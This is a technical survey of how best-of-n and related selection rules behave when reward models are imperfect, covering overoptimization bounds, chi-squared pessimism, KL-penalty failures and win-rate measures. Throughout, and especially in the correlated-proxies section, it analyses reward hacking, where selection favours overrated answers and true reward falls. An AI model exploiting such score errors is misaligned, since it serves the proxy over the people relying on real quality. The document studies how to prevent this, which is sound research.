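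Even when reward error has light tails, its dependence on answer quality can still cause problems. Gui and colleagues found that on Python problems, best-of-32 selection with some reward models, including a Starling-7B model, did worse than picking an answer at random. In Yano and colleagues' data, the scores of wrong answers had a higher variance than those of right answers in 16 of 18 combinations of reward model and task. For one of these reward models, RAMO, right answers to maths problems had a mean score of −2.1 and a variance of 2.0, while wrong answers had a mean of −3.2 and a variance of 4.3. If both distributions were Gaussian, a KL-penalised policy would raise the odds of a right answer by at most 30%, at T = 2.1. Below T = 1.05 the odds would be worse than the base policy's, and at T = 0.5 they would be less than a tenth of the base policy's.

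## The best number of samples when the average squared error is known

Measurements of a score's tail are fragile, but an operator can usually estimate its mean squared error by checking a sample of ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues worked out how well a selection rule can do with that figure alone. In their framework, true rewards and scores lie on a bounded scale, taken here as 0 to 1, and for a given prompt

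E_p0[(s − r)²] = e².

The errors can fall on any answers and depend on quality in any way. The system can draw any number of answers and see each one's score and base probability. Its regret is relative to a comparison policy, p\*, with coverage coefficient C. For example, C is 10 if p\* picks at random from the truly best tenth of answers.

### A floor under every method

Suppose C = 10 and e = 0.01. Divide the base policy's answers into ten equally likely groups, and give every answer a score of 0.5. In nine groups the true reward is also 0.5, but in the tenth it is 0.532. The mean squared error is then 0.1 × 0.032², which is 0.0001, as required. The comparison policy always picks from the tenth group, so its coverage coefficient is 10.

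The system cannot tell from the scores which group is better. Whatever it does, it picks from some group at most 10% of the time, and that group may be the better one. If so, its regret is at least 0.9 × 0.032, or about 0.028. Drawing more answers does not help, because the answers contain no information about where the error is.

The general floor is of order e√C. Huang and colleagues prove that for any base policy and any method, some arrangement of errors gives a regret of at least e√C/4, provided that C is at least 16 and some policy has a coverage coefficient that high. Their proof sets every score to zero and then arranges the errors against the policy p that the method produces, making each answer's true reward proportional to (p\* − p)/p0. The regret comes to

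e · √(Σ (p\* − p)²/p0).

If p stays close to the base policy, this is large for a comparison policy with a coverage coefficient near C, because p gives too little probability to the answers that are better than their reward scores indicate. If p has moved far from the base policy, the base policy can serve as the comparison, because the answers that p makes more likely may be worse than their scores indicate. The pessimistic algorithm in the next section matches this lower bound up to a constant factor.

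### The search term and the error term

Best-of-n has a weaker guarantee. To derive it, Huang and colleagues imagine a second rule that chooses from the same n answers so as to approximate p\*. It goes through them in order and accepts each answer y with probability w\*(y)/M, or with certainty if w\*(y) exceeds M, where w\* is the density ratio of p\* and M is a threshold. If it rejects all n answers, it returns one at random.

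The imitator differs from p\* for two reasons. First, it returns answers with ratios above M too rarely, but p\* gives those answers a total probability of at most C/M, because the ratio averages C under p\*. Second, it may reject all n draws. It accepts each draw with probability about 1/M, so this happens with probability about exp(−n/M). Setting M slightly below n, by a logarithmic factor, keeps both errors small, and the imitator then differs from p\* by about C/n.

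The regret of best-of-n is at most the sum of four differences:

- The true reward of p\* exceeds the imitator's by at most about C/n.
- The imitator's true reward exceeds its score by an amount of order e√C at most.
- The imitator's score never exceeds that of best-of-n, since both choose from the same answers.
- The score of best-of-n exceeds its true reward by at most e√n on average, because its coverage coefficient is at most n.

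Since n must be larger than C for the argument to work, the last item outweighs the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms,

regret ≲ C/n + e√n.

The search term, C/n, falls as the pool becomes more likely to contain answers as good as those of p\*. The error term, e√n, rises as best-of-n gives more weight to rare answers, where a small average error can hide large individual ones. For C = 10 and e = 0.01:

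| Samples n | Search term | Error term | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 640 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 2,560 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is lowest near 160 samples, at about 0.19, while the floor is about 0.03. At 10,000 samples the bound is useless because it is no lower than 1, the maximum regret on this scale. The curve is fairly flat near the minimum, so using half or twice the best number of samples raises the bound only to about 0.21.

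Setting the derivative to zero gives the general solution:

n = (2C/e)^(2/3), with a bound of about 1.9 · (Ce²)^(1/3).

The best n is therefore larger when the score is more accurate. Reducing e from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the best n from about 160 to about 740 and lowers the bound from 0.19 to 0.04. The floor falls faster, from 0.03 to 0.003, so the ratio of best-of-n's guarantee to the best possible one grows as the score improves.

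These figures are rough. The bound that the proof establishes, with its constants, is

C log(4/e²)/n + 2e√C + e + e√n,

for n of at least 2C log(4/e²). In the example, this is lowest at about 770 samples, where it equals 0.49. The constants are probably generous. Best-of-n's coverage coefficient is at most n²/(2n − 1), about half of n, which alone would reduce the error term by a factor of 1.4. The formula is more useful for showing how the best n changes with C and e than for choosing an exact number.

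### Why no choice of n does better

Huang and colleagues give examples in which best-of-n loses as much as the two terms suggest, so a better proof could improve the constants but not the exponent.

The example for the error term has three answers. The first is worthless and very common. The second has a true reward of 1, a score just below 1 and a base probability of 1/C. The third has a base probability of 1/(2n) and a score of 1, but its true reward is 1 − e√n (or zero, if e√n exceeds 1). Best-of-n returns this overrated answer whenever the pool contains it, which happens at least 39% of the time, so the regret of best-of-n is at least 0.39 · e√n. With 160 samples and e = 0.01, the overrated answer has a base probability of 1/320 and a true reward of 0.87, and the regret is about 0.05.

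The overrated answer in this example becomes rarer, and its error larger, as n increases. For any fixed overrated answer, the regret stops growing once nearly every pool contains it. The error term therefore gives the worst possible loss at each n, and true reward does not necessarily fall in proportion to √n as an operator draws more samples for one prompt.

The example for the search term uses a long list of answers, numbered from 1. The base policy returns answer i with probability 3/4ⁱ. The comparison policy returns it with probability 1/2ⁱ up to a cut-off, after which the density ratio stays constant. Before the cut-off, the density ratio doubles with each answer, but each answer adds only 1/3 to the coverage coefficient. With C = 10, the largest ratio can reach 2²⁷, or about 134 million.

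Now suppose that only answers far down the list are good, starting where the comparison policy's remaining probability is 1/(2n). The base policy's probability of a good answer is the square of that, 1/(4n²), so a pool of n answers contains one with probability at most 1/(4n). No rule that chooses from the pool can find a good answer more often than this, and the comparison policy finds one at least twice as often, so the regret is of order 1/n.

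Best-of-n's regret can be of order 1/n when n is small and of order e√n when n is large. These are equal at n = e^(−2/3), where both are e^(2/3). So even if we know e and C in advance and C is small, for every n there is some problem on which best-of-n's regret is at least of order e^(2/3), up to logarithms. At e = 0.0001, e^(2/3) is 0.002, about twenty times e.

### A comparison policy with a bounded density ratio

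The slow rate comes from comparison policies that give substantial weight to answers the base policy almost never writes. Best-of-n does better if p\* makes no answer more than C_max times as likely as the base policy does. The imitator can then set its threshold M to C_max and lose nothing to the cap. Its only remaining risk is rejecting every answer, so the search term shrinks exponentially:

regret ≲ exp(−n/C_max) + e√n.

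Taking n = C_max log(1/e) gives regret of order e√(C_max log(1/e)). Apart from the logarithm, this is the floor with C_max in place of C. With C_max = 10 and e = 0.01, the best n is about 50, down from 160, and the bound is about 0.08, down from 0.19.

For a random pick from the truly best tenth of answers, C_max is also 10, so the better result applies. It also applies to a policy that picks at random among all the correct answers. An exponentially tilted policy is different because its largest ratio can be exponentially larger than its coverage coefficient. The best number of samples therefore depends on which policies the operator wants to match. An operator who only wants to match a random pick from the top tenth can stop much earlier than one who wants to match every policy with C = 10.

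The number of samples also has a minimum. If the only good answer has a base probability of 1/C_max, a set of fewer than C_max/2 draws will include it less than half the time, and no selection rule can choose an answer that wasn't drawn.

### Exact scores and pass/fail scores

With an exact score, e is zero and the error term disappears. More samples never hurt, because adding an answer to the pool cannot lower the highest true reward in it. The operator's only reason to stop is the computation that more samples require.

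The saving from a bounded ratio is easiest to see when the reward is pass or fail and the system can check it exactly. If some policy with coverage coefficient C always gives right answers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the base policy gives them with probability at least 1/C. Best-of-n therefore fails with probability at most (1 − 1/C)ⁿ, which for C = 10 is below 1% at 44 samples. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a related regret bound for best-of-n under any exactly known pass/fail reward. The bound requires only approximate coverage, and the number of samples grows with the logarithm of one over the allowed chance of failure.

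A pass/fail score can also be wrong, for example when weak unit tests accept a faulty program. Suppose 18% of the base policy's programs are correct and pass, 2% are faulty and pass, and the rest are faulty and fail. If the system picks at random among the programs that pass, it returns a correct one 18% of the time with one sample, 53% with four and 87% with sixteen. This rate never falls as n grows, and it levels off near 90%, because selection gets no stricter once the pool contains a passing program.

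This holds for any pass/fail score whose passing answers are right more often than its failing ones. The coverage coefficient of best-of-n is at most one divided by the pass rate, so the error term also stops growing. Here that term is at most e√5, however many samples the system draws.

The final accuracy can still be poor. Suppose that on a harder problem only 0.1% of programs are right, and 2% are again faulty but pass. The mean squared error is 0.02 on both problems, but now only about 5% of passing programs are right, so accuracy never rises above that. The policy that always gives right answers has a coverage coefficient of 1,000 here, compared with 5.6 on the easier problem, and e√C is far above 1, so no guarantee based on the mean squared error could have ensured success.

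### When softer selection has lower regret

Aminian and colleagues compare best-of-n with soft best-of-n, measuring regret against the truly best answers. Let C_r be one divided by the base policy's total probability of the truly best answers, and let C_s be the same for the answers with the highest score. They measure error by

e_T² = T log E_p0[exp(D²/T)],

which is close to the mean squared error when the temperature T is high and approaches the largest squared error as T falls to zero. With unlimited samples, their bounds are:

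| Rule | Bound on regret |
|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n | e_T(√C_s + √C_r) + T log C_r |
| Best-of-n | e_max(√C_s + √C_r) |

Here e_max is the largest absolute error. With finitely many samples, both bounds gain the same extra term, which shrinks as n grows. Softening adds T log C_r because the system sometimes passes over the top score, but it replaces the largest error with a milder average. Its bound is lower when

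T log C_r < (e_max − e_T)(√C_s + √C_r).

Aminian and colleagues omit some square roots from their printed condition; the one given here follows directly from the two bounds. If the score is exact, best-of-n has the lower of the two bounds at every temperature.

A smaller upper bound on regret does not prove that regret is lower, and these bounds are looser than necessary. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality lets us replace both e_T and e_max with the ordinary root mean square error e. The bound is then e(√C_s + √C_r) for best-of-n and e(√C_T + √C_r) + T log C_r for soft best-of-n, where C_T is the coverage coefficient of the tilted policy. In this version, softening helps because C_T can be much smaller than C_s, which means that the system concentrates less on rare answers with the highest score.

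Suppose that 10% of answers have a score and true reward of 0.9, one in a million has a score of 1 and a true reward of 0, and the rest have a score and true reward of 0. The root mean square error is only 0.001. With unlimited samples, best-of-n always returns an overrated answer, for a regret of 0.9. Soft best-of-n at T = 0.02 returns one about 0.15% of the time, for a regret of about 0.001. The bounds based on e are 1.00 for best-of-n and 0.05 for soft best-of-n. Those of Aminian and colleagues are about 1,000 and 850, which are uninformative because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

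Softening would be a mistake if the rare answer were as good as its score, because best-of-n would earn a true reward of 1 and soft best-of-n about 0.9. The operator cannot tell from the mean squared error whether the score is right, but the mean squared error does limit how bad the outcome can be if the score is wrong.

Aminian and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, answered prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions designed to provoke harmful answers. They treated another language model's judgement as the true reward. With Beaver 7B, the weaker of two reward models, quality declined when n was large, and softening the selection reduced the decline.

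### The measured rise and fall

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true reward before this theory existed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human judgements by treating a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then selected answers with those. With d = √KL, the true reward under best-of-n, measured relative to the base policy, followed

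d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. True reward therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, where it still fitted well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and training on more comparisons also gave better results.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that independent Gaussian error could not explain the fall. They attributed most of it to selecting answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. Huang's error term makes a similar idea precise, but it concerns answers that the base policy rarely generates rather than answers unlike the training data.

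The theory explains why a peak can occur but does not predict the shape of the curve. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 multiplies the error term e√n by 7.7. Over the same range, the harmful term in the fitted formula, β·KL, grows by a factor of only 1.7. The errors in these experiments were evidently much less damaging than the worst possible errors with the same mean square. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that bounds based on mean squared error may be conservative. On one maths problem they examined, a reward model called ArmoRM gave its highest score to a right answer, so best-of-n would always succeed with enough samples.

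Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how the peak gain depends on the number of training comparisons, L, which they varied from 600 to 300,000. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, used a 70-billion-parameter model as a stand-in for true reward, and selected from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log L) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, compared with 99.0% for a line in log L and 57% for a line in L. The advantage of √(log L) over log L was clearer for the two larger reward models.

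Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. The comparisons involve at most 2L answers, and the system has no information to distinguish the others. Its gain therefore cannot exceed the expected maximum of 2L Gaussian rewards, which is at most about σ√(2 log 2L). Mroueh's ceiling of σ√(2 KL), where KL is the KL divergence, also applies. Raising the KL divergence beyond about log L therefore gains nothing, and the useful n grows like a power of L, between √L and L according to Aouad and colleagues' upper and lower bounds. If the mean squared error falls like 1/L, Huang's formula gives a smaller power, L^(1/3).

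In the version of this model that attains the predicted gain, harder selection stops helping but never hurts, because the score equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. A fall in true reward like the one Gao and colleagues measured requires a score that is systematically too high for the answers selection favours.

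## Pessimistic selection with a chi-squared penalty

With C = 10 and e = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the lowest bound on best-of-n's regret is about 0.19, while e√C, the order of the lower bound for any method, is about 0.03. Best-of-n falls short because a single number, n, sets both how widely the system searches and how hard it selects. A system that draws 10,000 answers to find the rare good ones must also return the one with the highest score, which may be the most overrated. Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, a rule with a second parameter, b, that limits how hard the system selects, so that the number of samples only determines how widely it searches.

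### Weights that rise in a straight line

The rule approximates the policy that maximises

E_p[s] − (b/2) · C_p,

where C_p is the coverage coefficient of p. This is a chi-squared penalty, because C_p is one plus the chi-squared divergence. The average selected error is at most e√C_p, and for any b > 0

e√C_p ≤ (b/2) · C_p + e²/(2b).

The expected true reward of any policy is therefore at least its penalised score minus e²/(2b). This lower bound is highest for the policy with the highest penalised score. Choosing a policy by the worst outcome consistent with the evidence is called pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset.

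To find the policy, write both terms as averages over p0: E_p[s] is the average of ws, and C_p is the average of w². The density ratio w must itself average 1. With a Lagrange multiplier t for that condition, each answer contributes (s − t)w − (b/2)w², which is largest at

w = max(s − t, 0) / b.

The policy never returns an answer that scores below the multiplier t. The weight of an answer that scores above t rises in proportion to the difference.

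The parameter b also caps the density ratio. The average of max(s − t, 0) is b, and it is at least the average of s − t, so t is at least E_p0[s] − b. If no score exceeds 1, then

w ≤ (1 − t)/b ≤ 1 + (1 − E_p0[s])/b.

At b = 0.1, no answer becomes more than 11 times as likely as under the base policy p0. If p0 produces an overrated answer once in 10,000 draws, this policy returns it at most 0.11% of the time.

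### The algorithm on five answers

Nobody can compute t exactly without knowing the whole distribution of scores, so the algorithm estimates it from a sample:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold t at which the excesses of the scores over t add up to nb.
3. Draw up to n new answers, accept each with probability max(s − t, 0)/(1 − t), and return the first one accepted.

The third step is rejection sampling. The system accepts an answer with probability equal to its density ratio divided by the largest possible ratio, so accepted answers follow the intended distribution. If it rejects all n answers, it returns one further draw from p0.

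Suppose n = 5, b = 0.2 and the scores are 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90. The excesses must add up to 1. If all five scores were above the threshold, t would be (3.10 − 1)/5 = 0.42. But 0.30 is below that, so we drop it and recompute t from the other four scores, which gives (2.80 − 1)/4 = 0.45. All four are above 0.45, so the search stops.

| Score | Excess over 0.45 | Estimated density ratio | Share of the selected policy | Chance of acceptance |
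|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 15% | 27% |
| 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.75 | 35% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 45% | 82% |

If new answers have the same mix of scores, the system accepts 36% of them, and it rejects five in a row about 10% of the time. A smaller b makes selection stricter. At b = 0.05 the threshold rises to 0.725, and only the top two scores remain, with shares of 30% and 70%. At b = 0.02 only the top score remains.

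### How close the rule comes to the floor

Let p_b be the exact chi-squared-penalised policy, C_b its coverage coefficient and C that of the comparison policy p\*. The regret of p_b is the sum of three differences:

- The true reward of p\* exceeds its score by at most e√C.
- The score of p\* exceeds that of p_b by at most (b/2)(C − C_b), because p_b has the highest penalised score.
- The score of p_b exceeds its true reward by at most e√C_b, which is at most (b/2)C_b + e²/(2b).

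When we add these up, C_b cancels:

regret ≤ e√C + bC/2 + e²/(2b).

The second term is the loss from caution and the third is the loss from overoptimization. The bound is smallest when these are equal, at b = e/√C, where it is 2e√C. This is eight times the proven floor of e√C/4, however small e is. For C = 10 and e = 0.01, the best b is about 0.003 and the bound is 0.063. Making b three times too large or too small raises the bound to only 0.084. An operator who knows e but not C can set b = e, which gives a bound of 0.087 in this example.

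Huang and colleagues prove the same three terms, with somewhat larger constants, for the algorithm that estimates t from samples. With the constants in their proofs, the bound in this example is 0.11, compared with 0.49 for best-of-n. The theorem requires n to be at least of order 1/b, up to a logarithm. Here the density ratio is at most 317, so about 1,500 new draws bring the chance of rejecting all of them below 1%. That is more than the 160 or so samples that suit best-of-n, but they also prove that on some problems any method that only samples and scores answers needs on the order of 1/e samples, up to logarithms, to reach the floor.

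For a fixed b, the guarantee holds for every sufficiently large n, so extra samples never weaken it. Huang and colleagues call the rule "scaling-monotonic", but note in a footnote that actual performance may fall as n grows if it starts out better than the guarantee. The version used in the experiments described below reuses the first pool in step 3 and falls back on best-of-n if it accepts nothing. In Wahi's five-answer example, with b = 0.01 and eight samples, this version is identical to best-of-8 and has an expected true reward of 0.68. As n grows, its expected true reward falls to 0.56, the value for p_b, while that of best-of-n falls to 0.10.

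In this example, true reward reaches 0.76 with b near 0.075, compared with at most 0.68 for best-of-n and 0.79 for top-fraction selection. Top-fraction selection does best here because the overrated answers have the highest scores, and it gives them no more weight than other answers above the cut-off.

### Why a KL penalty can fail at every strength

A KL penalty weights each answer by exp(s/T)/Z. With scores between 0 and 1, the largest density ratio can approach exp(1/T), which is about 22,000 at T = 0.1. Rejection sampling then needs about that many draws for each answer it accepts.

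A second problem remains even with unlimited computation. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) shows that sometimes no value of T gives good results. In its first example, a reward model learns from L comparisons between answers. Half the time, the base policy gives a decent answer, which the reward model correctly scores 0.5. The policy also gives an excellent answer and a worthless one, each with probability 1/(2L). The training data may well contain neither, so the reward model can confuse them and score the worthless one 1. All other answers are worthless and score 0. If T is below 1/(2 log L), the KL-penalised policy returns the overrated answer more often than the decent one.

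This example alone doesn't rule out a larger T. At T = 1/log L, the regret against always giving the decent answer is only about 1/√L. Huang, Zhan and colleagues therefore add a second prompt, on which the best answer is only slightly better than the rest, and use the same T for both. A large T fails to favour that best answer. With both prompts, every T leaves a regret of at least order 1/log L, while a chi-squared penalty achieves order 1/√L.

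The same conflict can arise within one prompt. Suppose half the answers have a score and true reward of 0.1 and nearly all the others have 0 for both, but one answer in 10,000 has a score of 1 and a true reward of 0. Then e is 0.01, and a policy that always returns the first kind has C = 2. The base policy's regret is 0.05. The best KL-penalised policy, at T = 0.16, reduces it only to 0.037, because a lower T would put too much weight on the overrated answer. The chi-squared-penalised policy with b = e/√C has a regret of 0.0013. (Best-of-10 does better still, at 0.0002, because the comparison policy's density ratio never exceeds 2.)

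Huang, Zhan and colleagues developed the chi-squared penalty for training, and inference-time pessimism adapts it to sampling. Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairwise comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO treats T log w as an answer's score and trains the policy to score preferred answers above rejected ones. Chi-squared preference optimization replaces log w with w + log w, where the added w comes from the chi-squared penalty. It keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty gives some answers zero probability, and their scores could not then be recovered from w.

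With a well-chosen penalty weight, the regret of this method is of order √(C/L), where C is the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy alone. The hidden constant grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Huang, Zhan and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best weight from data.

They also trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters to write summaries, which GPT-4o compared with a baseline. With a penalty weight of 0.05 and one pass through the data, the new method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the margin of error. After four passes, the new method won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With a tenth of that weight and four passes, the new method won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. At the same weight, the new method adds a chi-squared penalty to DPO's full KL penalty, so some advantage under weak penalties is unsurprising. The experiment is better evidence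 that the method tolerates a badly chosen weight than that its best result beats DPO's.

### A penalty derived from correlation

An operator may know how well the score correlates with true reward but not the size of its errors. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a chi-squared penalty from this knowledge. Let S and R be the score and the true reward, each rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let ρ > 0 be their correlation. We can write S as ρR + √(1 − ρ²) · U, where U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is uncorrelated with R. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, selection can raise the mean of U by at most √(C_p − 1), so

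E_p[R] ≥ [E_p[S] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C_p − 1)] / ρ.

The penalty applies to the square root of the chi-squared divergence and shrinks as the correlation improves. If the bound is positive, the policy earns more true reward than the base policy. This rules out reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as a fall in true reward below the base policy's level.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead find the worst true reward consistent with the correlation and choose the policy that does best against it. Their bound is

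E_p[R] ≥ ρE_p[S] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(C_p − 1 − E_p[S]²).

The second bound is at least as high as the first, and some true reward attains it exactly. For a Gaussian score with ρ = 0.8, the first bound guarantees best-of-4 a gain of 0.44 standard deviations, and the second guarantees 0.54. For best-of-16, both guarantee only 0.19. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' trained policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method.

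Both bounds depend on the policy only through its expected score and coverage coefficient. For a given coverage coefficient, the policy with weights max(s − t, 0)/b has the highest expected score. Both bounds therefore give the same family of policies when a system can choose any distribution over answers, and the correlation affects only the choice of b.

Mild selection of this kind has a predictable effect on true reward. If b is large enough for every answer to score at least t, the weights are 1 + (s − E_p0[s])/b, and

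E_p[r] = E_p0[r] + Cov(s, r)/b,

where Cov(s, r) is the covariance of score and true reward under the base policy. An operator can estimate it by having people rate a sample of ordinary answers. In Wahi's example the covariance is 0.104 and b can be as low as 0.30, which raises true reward from 0.309 to 0.65. That is nearly as good as best-of-8, and nothing else about the error matters.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in five settings. In one of them, they trained a language model with a small reward model as the score and a larger one as the true reward. The base policy's true reward was 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. With the best penalty weight of each type, the true reward was 16.81 under a KL penalty and slightly higher, 16.94, under a chi-squared penalty.

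In the other four settings, which involve long sequences of actions, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried penalising changes in the situations a policy reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, the choice of what to penalise mattered much more than the choice of divergence. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). Penalising changes in the policy's actions gave about −74 under either divergence, while penalising changes in how often each combination of situation and action occurred gave −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL.

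### Pessimistic selection in practice

Huang and colleagues compared inference-time pessimism with best-of-n on three sets of questions, using about 20,000 sampled answers per question. The table shows the relative change in accuracy from the base policy, and its standard error, on GSM8K with 8,192 samples. It lists the reward models from smallest to largest.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini, pessimistic | Phi-3-Mini, best-of-n | Mistral 7B, pessimistic | Mistral 7B, best-of-n |
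|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | +0.9% ± 0.9 | −5.6% ± 1.1 | +4.2% ± 1.8 | −12.1% ± 2.0 |
| Gemma | +5.6% ± 0.9 | +4.1% ± 1.1 | +25.4% ± 1.9 | +22.5% ± 2.1 |
| Llama | +12.0% ± 0.9 | +12.1% ± 1.0 | +57.3% ± 1.8 | +58.3% ± 1.9 |
| ArmoRM | +12.4% ± 0.9 | +13.1% ± 1.0 | +53.2% ± 1.8 | +63.7% ± 1.8 |

With OASST, the weakest reward model, pessimism prevented the loss that occurred with best-of-n, although its gain for Phi-3-Mini was within the error bar. With ArmoRM, the strongest, best-of-n did slightly better than pessimism for Phi-3-Mini and clearly better for Mistral. A small enough b would make the two rules nearly identical, so the gap for Mistral presumably results from the values of b that Huang and colleagues tried. They acknowledge that the rule may be too cautious when the scores are already too low.

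Huang and colleagues also gave pessimism an advantage in the comparison by choosing the best b for each case while fixing n at 8,192. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n performed about as well as the pessimistic rule, so the practical benefit of pessimism is mostly that a large n does less damage. That benefit still depends on b. For Mistral, a range of b values reduced overoptimization, but avoiding it entirely usually took some tuning.

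Huang and colleagues attribute the similar results to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong. On such tasks, best-of-n already comes within a logarithmic factor of the floor when the comparison policy picks at random among the right answers. Huang and colleagues expect a larger difference when rewards are graded, as when a marker also judges the reasoning behind a final answer. Their one preliminary test with a judge's preferences instead of right and wrong answers used AlpacaEval and was too noisy to distinguish the two rules. It also measured win rate, which Sriraman and Block consider a better measure than average reward.

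## Win rate in place of average reward

Huang and colleagues judge a selection rule by its average true reward and a score by its mean squared error. Sriraman and Block replace both measures with comparisons between answers, and their verdict on best-of-n is much more favourable. (Block is an author of both papers.)

### The case for counting wins

Sriraman and Block start from the fact that reward models usually learn from pairwise comparisons. Developers typically fit scores to annotators' choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which annotators prefer y to y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). When one answer is far better, nearly everyone picks it, so the choices reveal little about the size of the gap. An answer that is 10 units worse wins about one comparison in 22,000, and the number of comparisons needed to estimate rewards grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.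 A small squared error is therefore a demanding requirement. It also depends on the score's scale, which doesn't affect which answer best-of-n picks. Developers often test the finished system by comparisons too. AlpacaEval, for example, reports how often a judge prefers a system's answers to those of a reference model. Sriraman and Block conclude that comparisons should measure both the score's error and the rule's success.

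They measure success by the win rate against the base policy:

W_r(p) = P(r(y) > r(y′)) + ½ P(r(y) = r(y′)), with y from p and y′ from p0.

The base policy's win rate is ½. Let W_s(p) be the win rate computed with the score instead of true reward. If scores never tie, W_s(p) equals the average rank of the returned answers, which is n/(n + 1) for best-of-n and 1 − 1/(2M) for top-fraction selection. Beirami and colleagues explain the first value by imagining n + 1 draws, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. The opponent has the highest-scoring draw with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1).

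A theorem in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) supports using win rate. Suppose annotators disagree, so that no single reward explains their choices and the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model fail. A developer fits a Bradley–Terry score anyway, using unlimited comparisons between answers from p0. If the model can give each answer any score, the fitted scores rank answers exactly by their win rate against a random draw from p0, which voting theorists call the Borda score.

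Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that only a form of win rate respects comparison data. By their definition, such a measure favours whichever answer annotators prefer in a single comparison, and weights prompts, answers and opponents by how often they occur. Every such measure is an average of h(P), where P is the probability that annotators prefer the model's answer and h is an increasing function. These measures include average reward minus a constant, which results from h(P) = log(P/(1 − P)) when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

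### Pairwise error and excess density

Let ℓ(y, y′) be the disagreement between the score and the true reward about a pair of answers. It is 1 if the two rank the answers in opposite orders, ½ if only one of them ties the answers, and 0 otherwise. The pairwise error δ is the average of ℓ over pairs drawn from the base policy. Of the two extreme cases from the start, the constant error has δ = 0 and the rare error has δ = 0.0002.

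A small squared error does not guarantee a small pairwise error. Suppose half of all answers have a true reward of 1, the rest have true rewards between 0 and 0.0005, and the score adds or subtracts 0.001 at random. The mean squared error is one in a million, but δ is above 6%. Few users would care about these reversals, because the answers involved are almost equally good.

Sriraman and Block also replace the coverage coefficient. For a comparison policy p\* with density ratio w\*, their E_M-divergence is the part of the ratio above M, averaged under the base policy:

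X_M(p\*) = E_p0[max(w\* − M, 0)].

X_M is the share of p\*'s probability that a rule with density ratios capped at M cannot reproduce. If p\* picks at random from the truly best tenth of answers, X_M is zero for M of at least 10 and 0.5 for M = 5. X_M never exceeds C/(4M), so a policy with a small coverage coefficient C also has a small X_M when M is large.

### Where the factor of n comes from

For any rule p with density ratio w, the win rates by true reward and by score differ by at most

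E_p,p0[ℓ(y, y′)] = E_p0,p0[w(y) ℓ(y, y′)] ≤ δ · max w.

Only y comes from the selection rule, so only one density ratio appears. For best-of-n, that ratio is at most n, so the score overstates the win rate of best-of-n by at most nδ. This is the earlier inequality for average absolute error, with disagreements about pairs in place of |D|.

To compare best-of-n with p\*, Sriraman and Block use an imitator much like the one in Huang and colleagues' proof. It caps p\*'s density ratios at M and approximates the result with n draws. The cap costs at most X_M, the score's errors on the capped policy cost at most Mδ, and the risk of rejecting every draw costs at most exp(−n/M). Adding best-of-n's own nδ gives

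regret ≤ X_M(p\*) + (M + n)δ + exp(−n/M).

At M = n/log(1/δ) the last term is just δ. The regret in win rate is then of order nδ + X_M. (The published theorem multiplies nδ by a further log(1/δ), which its proof does not need.)

Sriraman and Block prove that every method has some problem on which its regret is at least a sixth of the smallest value of Mδ + X_M. In the proof, all answers have the same score, so the method can't tell which ones are good. Suppose 0.1% of answers have a true reward of 1 and the rest have 0, so that δ is about 0.001. Any method gives density ratios of 2 or less to answers that make up at least half of the base policy's probability. If the good answers are among them, the method returns one at most 0.2% of the time. A comparison policy that makes the good answers 100 times as likely returns one 10% of the time, and its win rate is at least 4.9 percentage points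 higher than the method's. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a factor of order log(1/δ) of the lower bound, and Sriraman and Block call it optimal in this sense.

This hard case depends on ties, because the score ranks nothing. If scores never tie, the same inequality gives a simpler guarantee:

W_r(best-of-n) ≥ n/(n + 1) − nδ.

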